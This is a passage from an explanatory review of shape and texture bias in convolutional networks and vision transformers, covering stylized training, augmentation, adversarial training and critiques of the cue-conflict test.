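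A network's preference for shape or texture therefore depends heavily on the order of training. A network trained on photographs and then on Stylized-ImageNet mostly follows shape, while one trained on both and then on photographs alone mostly follows texture. These networks readily changed their preference late in training, unlike the cats in the striped cylinders, whose visual cortex is most open to change during a limited period early in life.

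### Transfer between photographs and stylized images

Geirhos and colleagues also tested the ImageNet-trained and SIN-trained networks on each other's pictures, without any further training. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

| Network | Tested on ImageNet (%) | Tested on SIN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 |
| SIN-trained ResNet-50 | 82.6 | 79.0 |

The ImageNet-trained network loses most of its accuracy on SIN. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) reports an accuracy of 7.4% on the stricter top-1 measure. The SIN-trained network is slightly more accurate on photographs than on the stylized images it trained on.

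This asymmetry makes sense if the ImageNet-trained network relies on texture and the SIN-trained network on contours. Stylizing a photograph of a lemur replaces the fur with brushwork, so a network that relies on fur loses its main evidence. The SIN-trained network loses nothing comparable when tested on photographs, because the lemur's outline is still there and is usually cleaner than in the stylized version. The fur is unfamiliar, but the network has learned to classify objects under thousands of different surface patterns. The remaining cues are enough for it to get the exact category right 60% of the time.

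The result doesn't show that those cues are global shape. BagNets can't use the arrangement of distant parts, yet those trained on SIN also did slightly better on photographs than on stylized images. The variety of styles in SIN could also explain the asymmetry, even if neither network used contours more than the other, because a network trained on tens of thousands of painting styles may process a photograph as another style.

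Geirhos and colleagues describe the result as ImageNet features generalising poorly to SIN, but they tested whole networks, including the last layer, which turns the top channels into category scores. An ImageNet-trained network could contain good contour detectors and still fail on SIN if its last layer gave them little weight. A test of the features alone would freeze the lower layers and retrain only the last layer on stylized images.

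### The effect of starting from ImageNet weights

The SIN-trained network's 82.6% on photographs may partly reflect earlier training on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues mention only in their appendix that they started from ImageNet-trained weights throughout, after finding that these gave better results than random weights. The network had therefore learned from more than a million photographs before it was trained on any stylized images.

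Brochu (2019) states in *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* that Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks from scratch.

The head start weakens the comparison with controlled rearing, because the SIN-trained network is like a kitten raised normally before it saw the stripes. A closer match would be a network that starts from random weights and sees only SIN. Geirhos and colleagues evidently trained such networks but give no figures for them. Chen and colleagues, like Gavrikov and Keuper, tested the released SIN-trained network, which had the head start. It remains unclear whether a network without it would reach a shape bias of 81% and, if so, whether it would use the same kinds of filter.

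It is also unclear how much of the original training survived. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, started at 0.1 in the SIN training. That is a common value for training from random weights and ten times the initial rate for fine-tuning Shape-ResNet. Sixty epochs on that schedule could have changed the filters substantially. But starting from ImageNet weights improved the final results, so some trace of the original training probably survived. If old filters survived, the shift towards shape could have come from selecting among them.

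ResNet-50's architecture doesn't force it to prefer texture, and this conclusion holds regardless of the starting weights. After ordinary training on suitable images, the network follows shape in four out of five decisive answers. The preference for texture depends on the training data, since fine-tuning on photographs brings it back. Further evidence comes from Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, who trained convolutional networks on images with conflicting shape and texture and found that they learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture.

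Architecture may still influence how strong the preference is, since AlexNet and VGG-16 both learned from ImageNet photographs but differed widely in shape bias.

### Other datasets

Brochu repeated the stylization procedure on four smaller collections: 16,000 pictures of six types of dice, classified by number of faces; 25,000 of cats and dogs; about 10,000 of 120 dog breeds; and 101,000 of 101 kinds of food. He trained ResNet-34 and the much smaller SqueezeNet, both starting from ImageNet weights. Each cell in the table shows ResNet-34's accuracy on photographs, followed by its accuracy on stylized images. The figures for dog breeds and foods are top-5 accuracy.

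| Dataset | Trained on photographs (%) | Trained on stylized images (%) | Trained on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 99.9 / 50.7 | 99.8 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 99.8 |
| Cats and dogs | 99.2 / 87.4 | 97.8 / 96.0 | 99.1 / 96.4 |
| Dog breeds | 94.6 / 34.5 | 85.5 / 74.4 | 92.6 / 75.7 |
| Foods | 92.9 / 18.2 | 77.0 / 71.1 | 89.7 / 73.3 |

In all four collections, networks trained on photographs do much worse on stylized images, while networks trained on stylized images do slightly or considerably better on photographs than on stylized images. How much accuracy is lost by giving up texture depends on the task. Dice differ in shape, and the network trained on stylized dice recognises ordinary ones almost perfectly. Dog breeds and dishes often differ in coat, colour or surface, and training on stylized images lowers accuracy on photographs by 9 points for breeds and 16 for dishes.

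Brochu did not reproduce the gain in accuracy from training on photographs and stylized images together. Joint training left accuracy on photographs about the same for the two easy tasks and lowered it for the two hard ones.

He then tried to push the network further towards shape with domain-adversarial training, which adds a second output that learns to tell photographs from stylized images. The method reverses the sign of this output's adjustments before passing them back to the lower layers, so those layers become worse at distinguishing the two kinds of image while still learning the categories. A photograph and its stylized version share contours but not texture, so features that don't distinguish them should depend mostly on contours.

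Compared with joint training, the method raised accuracy on dog breeds by 1.2 points for photographs and 1.9 points for stylized images. It raised accuracy on foods by about 0.6 points for both. It made little difference for dice and slightly lowered accuracy on cats and dogs. Networks trained on photographs alone were still the most accurate on photographs of dog breeds and foods.

Brochu concludes that stylization and domain-adversarial training increase shape bias, but his experiments measure accuracy on stylized images, not whether the networks follow shape or texture when the two conflict. High accuracy on stylized images does not establish a shape bias. The jointly trained ResNet-50 classifies 91% of them correctly but still follows texture in two thirds of its decisive answers on cue-conflict images. Brochu's networks learned to classify images without their original textures, but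 they may still prefer texture when it is available.

### Vision transformers

Training on SIN has an even larger effect on vision transformers. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) trained two sizes of a transformer called DeiT on SIN. The tiny version reached a shape bias of 87%, and the small version, which has about as many weights as ResNet-50, reached 93%, close to the human figure of 96%. Accuracy also fell sharply, to top-1 scores on ImageNet of 40.5% for the tiny version and 52.5% for the small one. Part of that loss may have come from leaving out the many random alterations normally made to DeiT's training pictures, which Naseer and colleagues dropped because they made training on stylized images unstable.

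Style transfer also raises shape bias when used as a random alteration of training images. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) compared several kinds of alteration in a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50, and random style transfer gave the highest shape bias in both. The transformers had much higher shape bias than the ResNet-50s overall.

Naseer and colleagues also tried to keep both cues in one network. A vision transformer collects information from all the patches of a picture in an extra set of numbers, the class token, from which the last layer computes the answer. They added a second set, the shape token, and trained it to reproduce the answers of a SIN-trained ResNet-50. In the small transformer, answers from the class token were 75.3% accurate on ImageNet with a shape bias of 39%, while those from the shape token were 67.7% accurate with a shape bias of 47%. Both tokens draw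 on the same network and picture, so at least part of a difference in shape bias can come from how a network combines its features, without a separate set of features for each preference.

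## What other changes to training raise shape bias?

Several methods besides style transfer make a network rely more on shape, without giving objects the texture of something else. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached a shape bias of 62% with ordinary photographs, using larger crops and random changes of colour, sharpness and noise. Other researchers have raised the score by training on images with small, misleading pixel changes, by starting training with blurred and faded pictures, and by suppressing weak responses in an already trained network.

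### Why small crops favour texture

Hermann and colleagues found that convolutional networks can learn shape as easily as texture, based partly on tests with Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Since both are letters, neither task is harder in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter than the small one.

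Something in ordinary ImageNet training must therefore favour texture, and one candidate was random cropping. Each time standard training uses a photograph, it cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. Nearly half of the crops show less than half of the picture, so a crop from a photograph of a cat may contain only its flank. Most crops show some fur but few show the whole outline, so fur is the more reliable clue to the label.

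Hermann and colleagues tested this explanation by training four architectures with a fixed central crop instead of random crops. Shape bias rose from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet, from 11.2% to 15.8% in VGG-16, from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 23.1% to 27.9% in Inception-ResNet. ImageNet accuracy fell by 3 to 9 percentage points. Keeping random crops but raising their minimum size also increased shape bias and reduced accuracy in ResNet-50.

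### Colour, blur and noise

Random cropping is a form of data augmentation, which alters training pictures at random so that the network sees more variety. Hermann and colleagues tested six other kinds on ResNet-50, applying each to half the training pictures. Among these, cutout blanks out part of the picture, and Sobel filtering keeps only the places where brightness changes. The centre-crop networks in the table also trained without random mirror flips.

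| Alteration | Shape bias with random crops (%) | Shape bias with centre crops (%) | ImageNet top-1 with random crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 25.2 | 76.6 |
| Quarter-turn rotations | 19.4 | 19.1 | 75.7 |
| Cutout | 21.4 | 20.3 | 76.9 |
| Sobel filtering | 24.8 | 25.1 | 71.2 |
| Blur | 25.2 | 29.6 | 75.8 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 33.3 | 76.9 |
| Noise | 30.7 | 42.2 | 75.6 |

Noise raised shape bias the most, by 11 points with random crops and 17 with centre crops. Noise and blur both obscure fine surface patterns more than large contours, which may be why they work. Sobel filtering emphasises contours more directly than the other alterations, but it added only 5 points with random crops and none with centre crops.

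The effects add up. In the next table, each row keeps all the changes from the rows above it. "Stronger" means altering three quarters of the pictures instead of half, and "longer" means 270 epochs instead of 90.

| Training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet top-1 (%) | Sketches top-1 (%) | SIN top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 | 9.9 |
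| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 | 11.1 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 | 12.6 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| + stronger alterations | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 | 15.1 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 | 14.9 |

The last two networks follow shape in most of their decisive answers. Hermann and colleagues found that, for a given gain in shape bias, their networks lost about as much accuracy on photographs as networks trained on SIN. They argue that these alterations are closer than repainting to what people experience, because people see objects in varied light and at varied sharpness.

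A large rise in shape bias can bring little improvement in recognising objects without their usual textures, as the two right-hand columns show. Colour distortion alone accounts for most of the improvement on sketches. The last three changes raised shape bias by another 26 points but accuracy on sketches by less than 1 point. The network with 62% shape bias also recognises only 15% of stylized images, whereas *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* gives 56.2% for the SIN-trained ResNet-50.

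### Training objectives and architectures

Many ImageNet categories, such as the dog breeds, have similar shapes, so learning to name them might push a network towards texture. Hermann and colleagues tested this with networks whose convolutional layers had been trained without category labels. They froze those layers and trained the remaining ones to name ImageNet categories.

Networks trained to identify a picture's orientation had a shape bias of 47.0% with AlexNet and 32.3% with ResNet-50, compared with 29.8% and 21.9% after training on labels. Training networks to recognise altered copies of the same picture left AlexNet's score unchanged and lowered ResNet-50's to 14.4%. SimCLR, a newer method based on matching altered copies, gave ResNet-50 a score of 37.0%. But SimCLR uses colour distortion and blur, and a network trained on labels with the same alterations scored 40.4%, so SimCLR's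 advantage over standard training seems to come from the alterations rather than the objective.

Architecture also made a modest difference. Among 16 accurate ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to have higher shape bias, the opposite of the pattern for augmentation. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, lowered the score only from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. The networks still mostly followed texture under every objective and architecture in the study.

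### Teaching both cues at once

*Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* starts from the observation that a network needs both cues. Without texture it is hard to tell a lemon from an orange, and without shape a fur coat may look like a cat. The method uses AdaIN at half strength to give one training photograph the texture of another, for instance a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. Unlike the brushwork in SIN, the borrowed texture belongs to a second category, and the picture carries both labels:

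$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_s + (1-\gamma)\, y_t$$

Here $y_s$ is the label of the photograph that supplies the shape, $y_t$ the label of the one that supplies the texture, and $\gamma$ the weight on shape, usually 0.8. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss for one such picture is

$$L = -\gamma \log p_s - (1-\gamma)\log p_t$$

where $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities the network gives to the two categories. If it gives the chimpanzee 0.8 and the lemon 0.2, the loss is 0.50, the lowest possible value. If it gives the chimpanzee 0.99 and the lemon 0.01, the loss rises to 0.93. The network therefore has to detect the lemon texture as well as the chimpanzee.

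The researchers trained on these mixed pictures together with the original photographs. In the layers that normalise each channel, they kept separate statistics for each kind of picture, and they tested the network with the photograph statistics. The table compares the results with standard training. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 natural photographs that other classifiers get wrong. For ImageNet-C, the table gives the average error across its corruptions, so lower is better. The attack in the last row shifts each colour value by up to 16 of 255 levels in the direction that increases the network's error.

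| Test | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, debiased | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-1 (%) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | 2.0 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| ImageNet-C error | 75.0 | 67.5 | 67.2 | 58.9 |
| SIN accuracy (%) | 7.4 | 17.4 | 11.3 | 22.4 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 17.1 | 27.4 | 25.2 | 39.6 |

Training on two sets of pictures takes twice as long, so the researchers also doubled the length of standard training. This did not improve ResNet-50's accuracy, but it raised ResNet-152's to 79.1%, a little under half of the debiased network's gain. When they used the same mixed pictures but labelled them by shape alone, accuracy did not improve over standard training, with ResNet-50 scoring 76.2% and ResNet-152 scoring 78.6%. The gain in accuracy therefore depends on the double labels as well as the altered pictures.

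The researchers used sketches and photographs of materials, instead of the cue-conflict test, to check that the network had learned both shape and texture. The debiased ResNet-50 recognised 28.4% of sketches, compared with 27.9% for the network trained on shape labels and 23.8% for the standard one. After only its last layer was retrained, it classified 75.8% of the material photographs correctly, compared with 73.3% for the shape-label network and 74.6% for the standard one. A network trained on texture labels did best on materials, at 79.2%. Debiased training improved recognition from shape without the small loss on materials that came with shape labels.

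### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is a picture with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training produces such changes throughout training and teaches the network to give the correct label anyway. It looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst permitted change $\Delta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \le 3} L(\theta, x+\Delta, y)\right]$$

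Chen and colleagues approximated the inner maximum by adjusting each picture in seven small steps, each in a direction that raised the loss. The square root of the summed squared changes to all 150,528 colour values could not exceed 3. If the change is spread evenly, each value can shift by about 2 of 255 levels, which leaves the visible texture in place.

Shape answers nevertheless rose from 26.4% to 65.3% in AlexNet, from 25.1% to 65.6% in GoogLeNet and from 22.2% to 70.4% in ResNet-50. Small pixel changes may disrupt fine surface patterns more easily than large contours, so a network trained on such changes would gain from relying on contours. Chen and colleagues also found that the first-layer filters became smoother, which lets less pixel noise through. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell sharply, from 56.5% to 39.8% in AlexNet, from 69.8% to 43.6% in GoogLeNet and from 76.1% to 57.9%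 in ResNet-50.

They then tested each pair of networks on altered versions of pictures that both had classified correctly. When they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them, the standard ResNet-50 recognised 58.0% and the adversarially trained one 34.5%. On silhouettes, the standard network recognised 4.0% and the adversarially trained one 22.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks do better on all three kinds of picture with little or no texture, but in their results GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylized images after adversarial training.

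A later experiment conflicts more broadly with the earlier results. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) measured a shape bias of 57.2% in an adversarially trained ResNet-34, compared with 21.2% after standard training. But the adversarially trained network recognised fewer sketches, edge maps and black-and-white pictures (29.8% of the last, compared with 41.4% for the standard network), and did no better on silhouettes. Part of the conflict may come from the choice of pictures, because Kihara and colleagues tested all validation images, including those the weaker network could not classify even before they were altered. That can't be the whole explanation, because the adversarially trained network also lost a larger share of its own accuracy. The two groups also used different limits on the pixel changes and different ways of making black-and-white pictures, which could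 matter.

### Changing the network instead of the data

Shape bias can also rise without any change to the training pictures. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) inserted an operation called Top-K into trained networks. For each channel, it keeps the strongest responses across the picture and sets the rest to zero. If a channel has 196 positions and Top-K keeps 10%, about 20 values remain.

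Keeping only 10% or 20% of responses gave AlexNet and VGG-16 about as much shape bias as the best vision transformers in the comparison, or more. The effect varied widely between categories. Li and colleagues attribute the effect to a difference in response strength: strong responses mark the parts of objects, while texture produces many weaker responses. To support this, they generated pictures to match different sets of VGG-16 responses. Pictures that matched only the strongest responses showed the layout of the scene, while those that matched only the weaker ones showed local textures.

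This result bears on whether shape bias rises because a network learns new filters or because its existing filters gain influence. Top-K changes no weights, so the same filters can yield a much higher shape-bias score when the network discards part of their output.

Training with Top-K in place also helped. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on two sets of ten ImageNet categories and tested it on stylized versions. Accuracy rose from 49.3% to 55.4% on the first set and from 52.4% to 59.7% on the second, and accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by about 2 points on each. They also tried replacing all the surviving values in a channel with their average, which keeps the positions of the strong responses but not their exact strengths. Accuracy on stylized images was then 56.8% on the first set and 53.1% on the second, so positions alone were enough for the full gain only on the first set.

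The evidence for another architectural change is weaker. Max-pooling layers shrink a channel by keeping only the largest value in each small window. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) spread the sampled positions further apart, so each window covered a larger area. They froze the convolutional weights of a trained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and retrained only its last layer on six small datasets.

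| Dataset | Standard pooling (%) | Dilated pooling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 53.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 42.9 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 58.7 |

Sawada and colleagues interpret these results as a shift towards shape, but they did not run the cue-conflict test. The gains on silhouettes and traffic signs are small, and accuracy on sketches fell. The large drop in accuracy on dog breeds could simply mean that the frozen filters work less well with altered inputs.

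### A schedule modelled on infant vision

Newborns see blurred, washed-out images, and their vision sharpens over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures that improved in a similar way. They combined published measurements of acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to age 25, and processed the training pictures to match each age. In one version, each epoch stood for two months of life. All tests used sharp, full-colour pictures.

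Lu and colleagues compared three versions of the schedule with ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version that favoured accuracy reached a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about 4 points of accuracy. The version that favoured shape reached 90%, compared with about 96% for adults and 88% for children aged four to six. Lu and colleagues chose these settings partly for their shape bias on a smaller dataset, which could have inflated the scores on that dataset. But the same settings also worked on ecoset and ImageNet, and the balanced version raised shape bias in eight other architectures.

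The schedule changes acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour together, so Lu and colleagues trained models with every combination of the three. Changing only contrast sensitivity gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 85% for all three together in this comparison. Changing only acuity gave 41%, and changing acuity and colour gave 44%. The blur from low acuity, which earlier work on infant-like training had emphasised, therefore contributed much less than contrast.

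To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the method splits each picture into patterns of different spatial frequency and removes those weaker than a threshold that changes with age. Strong contrasts tend to lie along an object's large structures, while much surface texture consists of weak ones. This part of the schedule therefore removes texture from the early pictures and gradually restores it in later ones.

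Strong shape bias appeared after about ten epochs and remained as the pictures became clearer. Presenting the same levels of degradation in random order produced a lower shape bias. In the SIN experiments, later training on photographs removed the shape bias. The gradual shift to clearer pictures may explain why the bias lasted here, but the datasets and learning schedules also differ.

### Large models

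Training at very large scale can also raise shape bias. Li and colleagues mention a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters whose shape bias is close to the human level. Lu and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test on several large vision-language models, which process both images and text, but none matched the 90% shape bias of their ResNet-50, which had far fewer parameters and much less training data.

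They then tested models on IllusionBench, a set of pictures in which the elements of a scene together form a large hidden shape. Even when told to look for the shape, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified it in 21.2% of the pictures, GPT-4o in 15.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified it in 8.7%, and one trained on the infant-vision schedule in 36.2%. The three large models date from 2024 and 2025 and have successors, so their scores may understate what current systems can do.

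### One score, several causes

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the networks and training differ. Kihara and colleagues reduced this problem by training one architecture, ResNet-34, in several ways. One method used an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and therefore mostly registers edges. They trained the network on ordinary photographs and also to imitate the outputs of a second network, which was trained on event-camera recordings of the same photographs. The noise column gives accuracy on images with very fine-grained noise added.

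| Training | Shape bias (%) | Sketches (%) | Edge maps (%) | Shifted colours (%) | Fine noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 21.2 | 23.7 | 10.8 | 61.8 | 44.3 |
| With added noise | 25.8 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 62.6 | 58.2 |
| With event-camera teacher | 37.5 | 28.1 | 13.3 | 65.4 | 57.5 |
| Photographs and SIN | 42.8 | 30.8 | 25.8 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Adversarial | 57.2 | 21.3 | 4.4 | 50.6 | 64.5 |

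All four changes raise shape bias, but the resulting networks differ in how well they recognise sketches and edge maps. The adversarially trained network has the highest shape bias and is the worst at recognising both. The network trained on photographs and SIN has a lower shape bias but recognises nearly six times as many edge maps.

These interventions might still share a cause. Noise, blur, adversarial changes and low contrast sensitivity all make faint or fine detail less useful, so perhaps shape bias rises whenever a network stops depending on such detail. The table only partly supports this idea. The network trained with added noise tolerates fine noise almost as well as the one trained with SIN, but its shape bias is 17 points lower. Larger crops don't fit the idea either, because they leave the detail intact and raise shape bias by showing more of the outline.

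We therefore can't tell from the shape-bias score what changed inside a network. The SIN-trained network may have scored 81% because texture was uninformative in its training images, but repainting also affected the images' colour, fine detail and variety, which could also have contributed. Hermann and colleagues showed that such changes can raise the score on their own.

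## Does a higher shape-bias score mean that a network recognises shapes?

Shape bias compares shape answers with texture answers, so it can rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* with a network that identifies the shape in 8% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 2%, which gives it a shape bias of 80%. A network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% gets the same score, although it identifies each ten times as often.

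The score can also rise because a network gets worse at recognising textures. Suppose a network identifies the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 60%, which gives a shape bias of 25%. If further training lowers the texture figure to 20% and leaves the shape figure unchanged, shape bias doubles to 50%. Kim and colleagues quantized trained ResNets, which means they stored the networks' numbers less precisely. As they cut the precision from 32 bits to 2, shape bias rose while accuracy on photographs fell. When they scored the two cues separately, they found that the networks had become worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

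The SIN-trained ResNet-50's rise from 22% to 81% could therefore come from better recognition of shape, worse recognition of texture, or some of each.

### Problems with the cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test's texture cues contain more than texture and cover too much of the picture, and that its response screen steers people towards shape.

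A texture answer on this test can come from local shape, because style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with surface patterns. One of Burgert and colleagues' examples merges the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair. If bits of chair remain recognisable, a network that answers "chair" may be responding to their form. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Geirhos and colleagues count the small bottles in a "bottle texture" as texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues count the form of small parts as shape.

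The borrowed texture also fills the background, and because a convolutional network adds up evidence from the whole picture, it gets more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. Geirhos and colleagues' control supports this objection, because the networks' texture bias was weaker when the texture filled only a silhouette. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested the objection on 86 networks by erasing the texture outside the object's outline. Shape bias rose substantially, on a version of the score that adjusts for how well each network already recognises shapes. For networks without stylized training, erasing the background raised the score about as much as stylized training had raised it on the original images. Part of this gain may reflect better recognition of shape,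 since an outline is easier to see against a blank background.

One objection to the human scores is that people answered by clicking icons on a response screen that showed each category as a silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to outlines. Geirhos and colleagues' control with explicit instructions doesn't rule this out if those participants used the same icons.

Kim and colleagues found another reason to doubt the human figure of 96%. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. They also agreed with one another much less about texture, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.29, compared with 0.73 for shape (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). People may therefore prefer shape so strongly partly because they cannot identify some of the textures.

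Kim and colleagues blame the choice of categories and the lack of control over how strongly each cue appears. Boats and cars, for example, have plain metal surfaces that suggest no particular object. In other images the texture obscures the shape, as when elephant skin makes a keyboard unrecognisable.

These faults affect the level of the scores more than the comparison between networks. The SIN-trained and ImageNet-trained networks were tested on the same pictures, so excess texture in the background can't by itself explain the 59-point gap between their scores. But the excess texture does mean that 50% is not a neutral midpoint, and that the ImageNet-trained network's score of 22% overstates how much it favours texture when both cues are equally visible.

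### Removing one cue at a time

Even with perfect images, a cue-conflict test would measure only whether a network prefers shape or texture when the two conflict, not how much it relies on each, which is the accuracy it loses when that cue is removed. A network might follow texture in every conflict because texture is more conspicuous in those images, yet classify ordinary photographs almost as well with the texture removed.

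Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by altering 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, in four ways:

- To suppress global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares, which were about 75 pixels wide.
- To suppress local shape, they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths faint surface detail but keeps strong edges.
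- To suppress colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test. Each person saw only one version of any picture, for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They then chose from an alphabetical grid of category names instead of the silhouette icons, and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a network that learned to match pictures with captions, and ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network.

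| | Texture suppressed (%) | Global shape suppressed (%) | Local shape suppressed (%) | Colour suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. Modern training, which uses many more epochs and stronger augmentation, nearly halves the accuracy lost when small squares of the image are shuffled. CLIP comes close to the human figures in every column.

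They also trained ResNet-50 on satellite and medical pictures. Filtering out texture hurt performance much more on satellite pictures than on everyday photographs, and removing colour hurt it most on many of the medical ones. This agrees with the evidence from stylized training that a network's use of texture depends on its training data.

### What shuffling and filtering remove

The comparison between texture and local shape is fair only if the alterations suppress the two cues to a similar degree. Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest they don't. They measured texture by the amount of fine detail in a picture, and shape by how closely its edges matched those of the original. Shuffling the 6 by 6 grid left 18% of the shape score, whereas the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore probably lose more accuracy from the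 shuffling than from the filter.

The filter is designed to keep objects' contours, but it also keeps surface patterns with strong contrast, such as a zebra's stripes. The 80% figure therefore measures how well ResNet-50 does when only faint, fine texture is removed.

Shuffling has the opposite problem, because it can destroy coarse texture along with local shape. If the squares are smaller than the bottles on a shelf, for example, shuffling destroys the texture formed by the repeated bottles. It also disrupts finer textures when a square of fur lands beside a square of grass. A detector that covers 33 by 33 pixels, the largest patch size in the BagNets, fits entirely inside one of the 37-pixel squares at only about 2% of its possible positions. Everywhere else it crosses a boundary between squares, so shuffling would disrupt it whether it responded to an eye or to a patch of scales.

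The texture score stays at 100% after shuffling, but it doesn't measure this damage. It is sensitive only to fine detail, so broken coarse patterns hardly affect it. Burgert and colleagues also cap it at 100%, which hides any extra detail that the seams add.

Burgert and colleagues checked whether the seams alone explain the lost accuracy. They copied the seams from shuffled pictures and laid them over the unshuffled originals. With an 8 by 8 grid, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the seams alone and 0.07 after shuffling. With a 4 by 4 grid, it scored 0.81 and 0.55. The seams lower accuracy considerably, but rearranging the squares lowers it more.

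They also suppressed two cues at once, using networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on several photograph collections. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only colour remained. This supports their conclusion, but they made the pictures with the same filter and shuffling, so the same doubts apply.

Texture matters more when the categories are narrow. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after filtering and 24% after shuffling. The loss from filtering is nearly twice as large as on the 16 broad categories, where a network does not have to distinguish dog breeds. The 16-category test may also understate reliance on texture because Burgert and colleagues chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures may contain several strong cues,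 any of which would be enough to identify the category.

The results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. ResNet-50 depends heavily on structure that shuffling 37-pixel squares destroys, and much of that structure is probably local shape. But the network loses about 20% of its accuracy under a filter that makes people lose 2%, so it still relies on fine texture far more than people do. That reliance is compatible with a preference for texture in cue-conflict images.

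Burgert and colleagues concede several of these points. They accept that no alteration isolates a cue perfectly, filtered pictures can still contain visible texture, shuffled pictures still contain some shape, and both methods introduce artefacts. Networks with modern training may also have an advantage, because some of the alterations resemble the augmentations used in that training. Cutout, for example, breaks up a picture much as shuffling does. The human results come from brief exposures and a small set of categories.

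Kim and colleagues add that the method doesn't fully account for low-level texture, which fits the evidence about the filter. Their criticism that it remains tied to a ratio-based measure is weaker, since Burgert and colleagues report the loss for each cue separately. Kim and colleagues also found that the method doesn't detect a shift towards shape in networks whose training explicitly promotes shape. That counts against the method only if the training did increase reliance on shape, which is the point in dispute.

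Burgert and colleagues did not test any SIN-trained networks. Their results describe networks before stylized training, but do not show whether that training reduces reliance on texture or increases reliance on global shape.

### Separate pictures for shape and texture

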